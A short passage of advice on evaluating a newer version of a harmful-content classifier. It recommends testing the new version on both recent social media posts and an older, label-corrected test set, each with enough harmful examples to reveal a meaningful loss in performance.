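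A team that tested the newer version only on recent social media posts would have seen the improvement and missed the loss. Before switching, a team should test both versions on recent messages and on its older test set, with any outdated labels corrected. Each set needs enough harmful examples for the team to detect a loss that would matter.
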